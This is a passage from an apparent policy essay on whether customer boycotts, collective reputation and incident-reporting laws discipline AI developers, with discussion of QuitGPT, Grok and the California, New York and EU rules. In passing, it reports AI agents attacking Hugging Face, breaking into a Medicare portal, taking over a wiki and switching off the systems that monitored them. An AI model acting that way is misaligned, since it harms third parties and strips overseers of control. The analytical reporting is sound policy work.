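An open question about frustrations is more useful, because respondents could raise whatever they liked. Of 170 answers, 22% were about invented facts, 15% about refusals and other content restrictions, and 3% (five people) about sycophancy. None of the ten most common complaints concerned harm to other people, although asking users what frustrates them is not a very good way to find out whether they worry about such harm.

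Users avoid AI products with faults that they notice and dislike, such as invented facts and code that fails. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, fully informed participants almost never picked a bad system, though they used the good ones too little. A developer that reduces these faults can expect to gain customers.

Users favor sycophantic chatbots because sycophancy feels like good service. Better information may help less here than it did with restaurant kitchens, since a user who learns that a chatbot is too agreeable may still enjoy talking to it. An employer that pays for an assistant might judge differently, because it doesn't enjoy the praise and suffers the consequences when the assistant praises a bad plan.

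User preferences also make some harm to other people more likely. A refusal to write a fake review protects people who will never know about it, but it annoys the user who asked. Many complaints about refusals are reasonable, since models also turn down harmless requests, but a developer that loosens its restrictions in response may remove useful safeguards along with the pointless ones. When users can't see a danger to others in the answers they get, their choices neither encourage nor discourage it.

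It is less clear how much more people would pay for a safer assistant. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 43% said they would keep their plan, and the rest said they would move to a cheaper one, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. More than 80% of respondents already used at least two assistants, so they could easily reward a safer developer or leave one that charged more to cover the cost of safety. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment the good systems cost no more than the bad ones, and Cheng and colleagues' participants paid nothing for either chatbot, so neither result shows that customers would pay the reputation premium that Klein and Leffler's careful firm needs.

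## Whether customers leave after a public failure

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to give up ChatGPT, is the largest boycott any AI developer has faced. It began in January or early February 2026 as a political protest. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records of donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He gave $25 million, some of it to a fund that supports President Trump, according to The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026). The organisers also objected that the US immigration agency used a tool built on OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants. At first the campaign had only thousands of pledges.

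The boycott grew because of a military contract. On 27 February, Anthropic lost its work for the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which Fortune (2026) valued at up to $200 million. The Pentagon had by then agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many users still urged each other to switch to Claude.

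Nobody claimed that ChatGPT had become less accurate or more dangerous to use, so the boycott is weak evidence about how customers respond to a defective product. It is a better test of whether customers can hurt a developer when almost everything is in their favour. OpenAI had announced the decision itself, so nobody had to trace it to the company. A good free substitute was available, and its maker had just turned down the same customer. People also acted for the sake of others, since most of the people an army watches or shoots at do not subscribe to ChatGPT. However, many of OpenAI's customers probably did not object to the deal. A few weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets, and that they were evenly split on using it for surveillance.

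### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published the boycott's best-known figure. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% between Friday and Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's number. The News International instead reported that the uninstall rate had "surged to 295 percent", which would mean there were more uninstalls than installed copies of the app.

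A percentage rise doesn't show how many people left without the number who normally leave, which Lee doesn't give. She reports that daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. A week earlier, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had found that 44% of American adults, nearly 120 million people, used ChatGPT. The table shows what a tripling would mean for two assumed normal levels of uninstalls.

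| Uninstalls on a normal day | Extra uninstalls after 4 days | Extra uninstalls after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 160,000 (0.1% of American users) | 1.2 million (1%) |
| 100,000 | 800,000 (0.7%) | 6 million (5%) |

The figures in the 30-day column are probably too high. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, found that uninstalls peaked at about three times their usual level in the week of 9–15 March, so they must have been lower in other weeks.

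Deleting an app also doesn't mean giving up the product, since someone who removes ChatGPT from her phone can still use the website or reinstall the app the next day. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday, but after Sunday's figures Lee puts it only 2% below the previous week. Some of Saturday's fall was probably due to the weekend. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on Monday.

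The organisers of the ChatGPT boycott claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, though BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) treated them all as people who had left. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

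Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, calculated what a much bigger boycott would have cost OpenAI. If ten million people left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, the company would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. In the earlier reputation formula, if a firm would lose only 0.4% of its profit when customers found out, it needs 250 times as much profit for safety to be profitable as a firm that would lose everything.

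Losing those subscribers for two years would cost OpenAI $240 million in sales, more than the maximum the Pentagon had agreed to pay under the contract that caused the loss. A boycott on that scale could therefore make one unpopular deal unprofitable, although it would hardly affect the company as a whole. But Alberto deliberately chose a high number, ten million, and a first military contract may lead to others.

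### How much of Claude's growth came from the boycott

Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store on 28 February and had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, but Huang notes that the gap remained much narrower than before. App-store rankings mainly reflect new downloads, so a small app can come first. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's at the time, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A boycott too small to hurt a market leader can greatly benefit a smaller competitor and give it a reason to refuse the next unpopular contract too.

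But Claude was already growing quickly before the dispute came to a head, rising from 124th on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February. In between, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates the steepest rise in paying subscribers to late January and February, and credits new products and marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute. Some people had moved from ChatGPT to Claude even earlier. In a late 2025 survey by Awan and colleagues, 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant came from ChatGPT.

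Subscription records show a similar pattern. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. About a quarter of those who started with both kept only Claude, and 5% kept only ChatGPT. These people had found an alternative before the boycott began, so many of them may have decided that they didn't need two subscriptions. The figures may also miss some cancellations, and they don't show how many people would have left anyway.

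ChatGPT's share of the market fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, the month of the boycott, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The timing seems to be mostly a coincidence. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives the longer series:

| Share of AI assistant users worldwide | December 2024 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
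|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.3% | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Google Gemini | 18.2% | about 27% (implied by user numbers) | 27.7% |
| Claude | not given | 3% | 10.3% |

During 2025 ChatGPT's share fell by slightly more than one percentage point a month. At that rate it would have dropped to 49.7% in March and 47.6% in May without any boycott. Its actual share in May was about one point lower, which reflects the combined effect of the boycott and everything else that changed in early 2026.

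Gemini made most of its gains before the boycott. Huang attributes its growth to Google's ability to put Gemini on Android phones and in its other services, a cause unrelated to the Pentagon. The chatbot that gained share in the first five months of 2026 was Claude, which grew from about 60 million monthly users to 245 million. Almost a third of those new users were in India, and they probably didn't choose a chatbot mainly because of an American military contract.

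A company's market share can also fall without customers leaving. ChatGPT gained about 60 million monthly users over those five months, but its competitors grew faster. The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads* reports that about 20% of the people who use ChatGPT on the web in a given week also use Gemini. Someone who starts using a second assistant reduces the first one's share even if they keep using both. ChatGPT still dominates by number of visits, with 81% of all visits to six leading chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

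### Grok gained users during its image scandal

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and children and post them on X, Elon Musk's social network. Indicator reported a flood of such images well into the second week. Unlike the Pentagon contract, this was a product failure. But the customers who requested the images got what they wanted, and most of the people pictured were not Grok's customers.

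Grok's use increased during the backlash over its sexualized images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that its US market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Aigazine, citing the web-traffic company Similarweb, reports that monthly users rose from about 47 million to just over 60 million and downloads from about 11 million to 16 million. Kantrowitz (2026) observed that downloads surged at the start of the year, just as news broke that Grok would undress people on request.

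The scandal may have attracted some users, through publicity or because they wanted to make such images. But Grok would probably have grown anyway, since January was its fourth straight month of growth and its American share had been only 1.9% a year earlier. New users still outnumbered any who left in disgust.

Pressure to change the product came mainly from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X. The company first restricted image requests on X to paying subscribers, which suggests it was not worried about losing customers over the feature. A few days later, it announced broader limits on editing pictures of real people.

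Grok did lose users in the spring. JFeed reports that monthly downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, by a different company's count, and that daily users of the mobile apps fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. People could have been reacting late to the failure, or some could have lost interest once Grok refused to make the images, which would mean that xAI lost them by fixing the problem. Competition is a simpler explanation, because Claude and Gemini were both growing quickly at the time.

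### After OpenAI's agents misbehaved

OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, are closer to the failures that market discipline is supposed to prevent. Most of them became public between July and October. In late July, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists just over a billion weekly users at the end of August and 1.2 billion by September or October. Paying users rose from about 59 million in February to more than 100 million in December.

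OpenAI also found customers for a product that requires a good deal of trust. In September it introduced dots, personal agents that work without being prompted. With permission, a dot can sign in to a user's accounts and pay for purchases, but the user must confirm each payment. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI could evidently still sell this product despite news of other agents breaking into computers.

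ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the incidents. OpenAI's total of paying users combines consumers and businesses, so it can't show whether any company cancelled a contract. A business that signed for a year may also be unable to leave until the year ends.

Business customers seem to have more influence on which developer succeeds. Mediasat reports that Anthropic earned $17 billion in its latest quarter, while OpenAI brings in about $10 billion a quarter, even though Anthropic has far fewer customers. Businesses may value Anthropic's reputation for caution. But by early 2026, before the agent incidents, Anthropic already had 40% of business spending on language models, against OpenAI's 27%, according to Alberto. In programming, its lead was 54% to 21%. Revenue totals don't separate companies that buy Claude for safety from those that buy it because it writes better code, so they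 can't be used to measure how much safety is worth to customers.

Investors' reactions are harder still to measure. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange when the incidents became known, so economists can't compare the share price before and after, as they did with drug recalls. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a false statement about a space telescope. But Microsoft had presented a rival product the day before, and investors may have worried more about Google falling behind than about Bard's accuracy.

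### When one company's failure hurts its rivals

Collective reputation is the trust that customers place in a whole industry. When one firm fails publicly, its rivals can lose some of that trust but also gain customers, and either effect may be larger. During the boycott of ChatGPT, the gains were larger. Claude's downloads jumped, and even Gemini's rose by 9% on 28 February, compared with a usual daily change of 2%.

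*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal, which began when regulators exposed the company, also reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars. Some people who avoided Volkswagen must have bought one of these other German cars instead, but the damage to the reputation of German carmakers lost those brands more sales than they gained from the switch.

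People may generalise even more readily about AI. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran experiments in which participants read about a mistake in a government service. A mistake by an AI system made participants doubt other AI systems more than a mistake by a human official made them doubt other officials, apparently because they thought of AI systems as more alike than people are. Customers easily told OpenAI and Anthropic apart in February because the companies had made opposite decisions, but they might not do so after an accident that looked like something any AI could have done.

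A firm has less reason to be careful when customers judge its industry as a whole. Suppose five equally large developers share a market, and an accident at one of them reduces the industry's total profit by 100. The careless developer loses all 100 if customers blame it alone, but only 20 if they blame AI in general, because its four rivals also lose 20 each, however careful they were. Restaurant franchisees share a reputation too and face the same temptation to be careless, but the chain's owner can inspect them, whereas an AI developer has no such power over its competitors.

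A public failure can also discourage a company from advertising its safety. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, describes how airlines came to avoid the subject. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, since any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am nevertheless advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert whom Gioino cites believes this finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

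Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted, and she suspects it made viewers afraid of every AI company, including Anthropic. She concedes that the same message reassures engineers, investors and corporate buyers. Businesses spend much more than ordinary users, so reassuring them may be worth frightening the public.

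The airlines' silence about safety is a poor model for AI in one respect. Passengers can ignore differences in safety between airlines because regulators require all airlines to meet a high standard. If AI developers agreed today to stop talking about safety, customers would lose one of the few ways they have to compare developers.

An industry can lose public trust so completely that governments act against all its members. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of Germany, which shut down all its nuclear plants after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, although German operators had no part in the accident. The threat of a similar reaction gives AI developers a shared reason to prevent disasters, but each would still prefer the others to pay for prevention.

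### Falling trust and rising use

Americans are using AI more, but their trust in the companies behind it has fallen, or at least not risen. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults using ChatGPT had grown from 34% to 44% in a year, while about six in ten adults lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Late in the year, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that 33% had confidence in tech company leaders, the lowest share for any group in the survey.

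Many people must be using products from an industry they distrust. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and Gallup found the sharpest fall in trust among people under 30, from 30% to 20%. Some of the distrust may also come from people who don't use AI, since about half of American adults never use a chatbot.

Customers may not need to trust AI much for the tasks they give it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a first draft can judge the result herself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of respondents said they had used AI to research something, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

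Much of the distrust also concerns harms that customers cannot avoid by leaving. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who fears for her job cannot protect it by cancelling ChatGPT, and may well decide to get better at using it. Employers also make some of the decisions about whether to keep using a chatbot, and 38% of employed adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for work. Collective reputation adds to the problem, because a person who distrusts all AI developers equally has no reason to switch from one to another.

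Distrust may still keep some people from becoming customers. Most people who don't use chatbots say they aren't interested, but many also cite worries about privacy and accuracy, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Higher earners, whom developers presumably most want as subscribers, are less distrustful. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), net trust in AI companies (the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them) was +11 points among people earning at least $100,000 a year and –22 among those earning less than $50,000.

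Many Americans want the government to act instead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said it was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In a September 2026 survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China.

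## Incident reporting for AI

American companies generally have to tell the government when their drug, car or medical device seriously injures someone, but chatbot developers generally don't. Incident reporting, which collects accounts of harm or near misses from firms, users or professionals, could help people trace harms to AI products and let others know about them. These are the two steps of market discipline that most often fail for AI.

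Gailmard and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, studied reporting systems in medicine, transport and computer security to work out what one for AI would need. Its designers would face six choices:

| Choice | What Gailmard and colleagues favour for AI |
|---|---|
| Which events | At first only severe ones, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model |
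| What to report | Specified facts in a standard form, so that agencies can compare cases |
| Who reports | Developers must, while deployers and users may |
| When | No single deadline, but they cite one day for crashes of driverless cars and 72 hours for data breaches in Europe |
| Who sees the reports | A central office, the agencies that know the field, and the public in anonymised form |
| Penalties and protections | Lenient treatment for a firm that reports promptly, unless it was wilfully negligent |

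They would keep the compulsory part narrow because a broad duty could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users complained, the agency would receive about 1,200 reports a week about that product alone. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. A narrow duty can also be expanded later. California has amended its data breach law several times, for example to cover fingerprints and other biometric data.

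Vague reporting duties help companies that would rather not report. Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that when the American road-safety regulator didn't make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One of them later recalled its cars for the same fault.

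Voluntary reports would cover milder harms and near misses, which are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI agent's failed attempt to break into a server is a near miss, and a developer can learn almost as much from it as from a successful attack.

But as Gailmard and colleagues concede, no reporting system can capture harms that nobody recognises. Such systems would therefore miss harms like the 5,000 extra cases of depression in the earlier example.

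### From a sick user to the public

A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT told him his symptoms weren't dangerous, so he put off seeing a doctor. The symptoms came from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. Suppose his account is right and the Stanford system already existed.

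The pastor was in a better position to report than many victims would be. He survived, learned what was wrong with him, and remembered what the chatbot had said. If he had died at home, his family might never have opened the conversation. The hospital would have recorded an embolism and probably nothing about a chatbot.

He might complain to OpenAI first. Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what happened. An employee would have to recognise his message as a report of a serious injury, find the conversation, and note which version of the model was running. The company would then decide whether the case met the legal definition. Its lawyers could reasonably argue that the delay might have made no difference.

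If OpenAI or the pastor sent a report, the receiving office would need to pass it to people who understand medicine. They could learn little from one report, since people ignored the symptoms of embolism long before chatbots existed. The public might eventually see one more case in a table, perhaps without the product's name.

Suppose this kind of advice seriously harms 1,000 people a year, and that half of them connect the harm with the chatbot and a tenth of those report it. If the developer finds the conversation in four out of five of the reported cases, and half of these meet the definition, the regulator receives 20 reports. That is 2% of the true number, which is lower than the usual reporting rate for drugs.

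Yet a reporting system for AI doesn't have to count every harm to be useful, because 20 similar reports could be enough to show a developer where to look. The developer could then search its records for other conversations about the same symptoms and put the same questions to its current model within a day.

Without an incident reporting system, complaints about chatbots can end up in court. By November 2026 at least eight American states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, partly over dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

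### The law in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require some reports from developers of the most capable models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or somebody gains unauthorised access to it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls | Much the same as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of vital infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
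| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What customers learn | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 | The office's annual report | Nothing that the law guarantees |

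California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives one man bad medical advice, and it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

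The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer calculations than that would not have to report on it.

In Europe the pastor's case might count as a serious incident, because the AI Act's definition includes serious harm to one person's health. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of vital infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The AI Act places a separate reporting duty on companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software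 that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Australian Medicare break-in shows how much difference a reporting deadline can make. OpenAI's security team had written up the case by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, but the company waited another 29 days to tell Australia. If California's 15-day limit had applied, a report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, or by 17 August under the code's five-day limit. Both limits start only once the developer knows about the incident, so neither would have shortened the first 54 days. Under either law, the report would not have gone to the Australian agency with the open security hole.

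California may soon tighten its incident reporting rules. In November, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the rules cover more incidents and that the state cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

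### The first reports

The European Commission has received at least one incident report. A spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed one about the agents that took over a German wiki, but he would not give the date, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The agents had been active there from May to early July, and independent researchers had already published their own account.

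OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems after a software distribution site. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The legal scholar Herbosch concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

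Companies have also reported incidents to regulators informally. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission about their agents' attacks before announcing them in July, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission could not yet fine them for failing to report the attacks.

In California, the public can't find out whether any developer has filed an incident report, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its internal agents had switched off the systems that monitored them. This is probably the closest known case to California's category of a model that deceives its developer, but any report OpenAI made to the state about it would be confidential.

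### A reason not to look

A duty to report incidents soon after discovering them gives a company a reason not to look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its old test and training runs, and would not have had to report it if it had never searched.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs $100 million if somebody else exposes it. The developer saves money by reporting whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. But suppose a developer that never looked for incidents can plead ignorance, so that exposure costs it only $40 million. Now it saves money by looking and reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, it would report any incident it found, so it saves money by not looking.

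A fine for failing to report can't make a company report incidents it doesn't know about. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny for OpenAI, which takes in about $10 billion a quarter, or $1 million every 13 minutes. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI at its current revenue.

A duty to look for incidents would help more. OpenAI itself has asked California to make developers monitor models in training for possible serious incidents. Regulators would still need a way to check that developers comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The EU's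 AI Office, which has more power, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of the questions concerned how they monitor models already on sale, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Staying silent about an incident is riskier for a developer when insiders and other businesses can report it. The AI Office accepts anonymous tips from people who work with developers, and complaints from companies that build products on a developer's model. The EU gives ordinary users less help. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers, the duties most relevant to ChatGPT. California's portal, however, lets members of the public report critical safety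 incidents.

Mandatory reporting seems to have made companies more careful with personal data. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These results suggest that firms respond to a reporting duty by improving their security, but also that they use gaps in its definitions to avoid reporting.

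Companies also fear that lawyers will use their incident records against them, and courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. McGregor therefore advises companies to collect incident reports internally and have their own lawyers turn the reports into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer fairly quickly, but it would do nothing for market discipline, because customers would never learn which company had needed the most fixes.

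He advises governments to begin with security incidents. They have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies resist this less because the reports are not mainly evidence of harm for use in court. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June, would define the kinds of AI incident and lay the groundwork for federal reporting. A system that started with security would cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover cases like the pastor's until it expanded.

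### Eighty incidents

A company that looks hard for safety incidents and reports them honestly may seem more dangerous than a rival that does neither. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

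CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI has a point, since a developer that had never counted its lost agents could not have reported how many there were. But about 700 agents allegedly took part in a real attack on another company, and the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety measures. Other developers may still decide to tell Attorney General Bonta's office as little as they can.

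American aviation faced a similar problem and dealt with it by having an agency other than the regulator collect some reports. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish them. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may not use a report to take action against the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards that no other source had identified.

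Confidentiality alone doesn't explain this success. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to take part. The FAA involved the aviation industry from the beginning and runs some of its other programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. AI developers also compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

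The people who report to NASA are mostly individuals who fear for their licences. In AI, the closest equivalent would be an engineer who saw an agent misbehave and feared for her job. A confidential channel might work well for her even if her employer refused to take part.

However, the NASA system has a serious drawback for market discipline, because passengers can't avoid a careless airline if the reports leave out its name. Flying still became much safer because airlines, manufacturers and regulators used what they learned, but the pressure didn't come from customers.

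In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered developers of driverless cars to report serious crashes, at first within one day, and it publishes the reports with the companies' names. Gailmard and colleagues say the fast reports helped the agency find software faults and get companies to issue timely recalls.

A dishonest incident report can cost a company more than the incident itself, as it did for Cruise, a driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended its permits, Cruise paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in 2024. Video of the accident made the omission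 easy to prove. Chat logs could do the same for omissions in AI incident reports if regulators could demand them.

A crash-reporting rule misses failures in which the car hits nothing. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, for example by blocking ambulances. California will expand its own reporting rules for driverless cars from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

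Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest separate systems. AI could have public reports that name the developer for serious harm, and confidential reports for near misses. California's current law mixes the two awkwardly. It keeps developers' names from customers, but its reporting rules don't bar the state from using the reports against developers.

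### How many users, and doing what

Publishing developers' names would also mislead customers if the reports came without usage figures. Suppose one developer reports 40 serious injuries among 800 million users, and another reports ten among 20 million. The first has four times as many injuries but a tenth of the injury rate. Ranking the two by number of injuries would make the more dangerous product look safer.

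Gailmard and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and say that regulators need statistics on how people use each model. The number of users isn't enough. If two chatbots each have millions of users, the one people consult about chest pain will appear in more medical incident reports than the one they use to write software, even if it gives better medical advice. Developers can count conversations by subject, and a law could require them to send these counts with their incident reports.

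The counts would still depend on how hard each company looked for incidents. Aviation reduces this problem by collecting reports about the same event from different people. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's database. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI incident reporting is unlikely to reach that figure, because bad advice is harder to recognise than a dead bird on a runway. But reports from hospitals, deployers and users would let a regulator compare the developer's reports with other sources.

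### Private conversations

A useful report about the pastor's embolism would have to describe what he told ChatGPT about his health. He could agree to that, and by suing he largely did. But a developer that searched its own records for similar cases would find conversations with people who had never complained, and those conversations might also mention their relatives or employers.

The first report needn't include users' conversations. California's form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Investigators could ask for a conversation later, with names removed and, where possible, the user's permission. They need only counts to find out how often a fault occurs.

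Some governments want developers to disclose more about their users. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A duty to warn the police about a dangerous user may be justified, but it serves a different purpose from a duty to report a dangerous product. If users think both kinds of report go to the same office, those harmed by a chatbot may be afraid to say so.

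## Liability, insurance and independent audits

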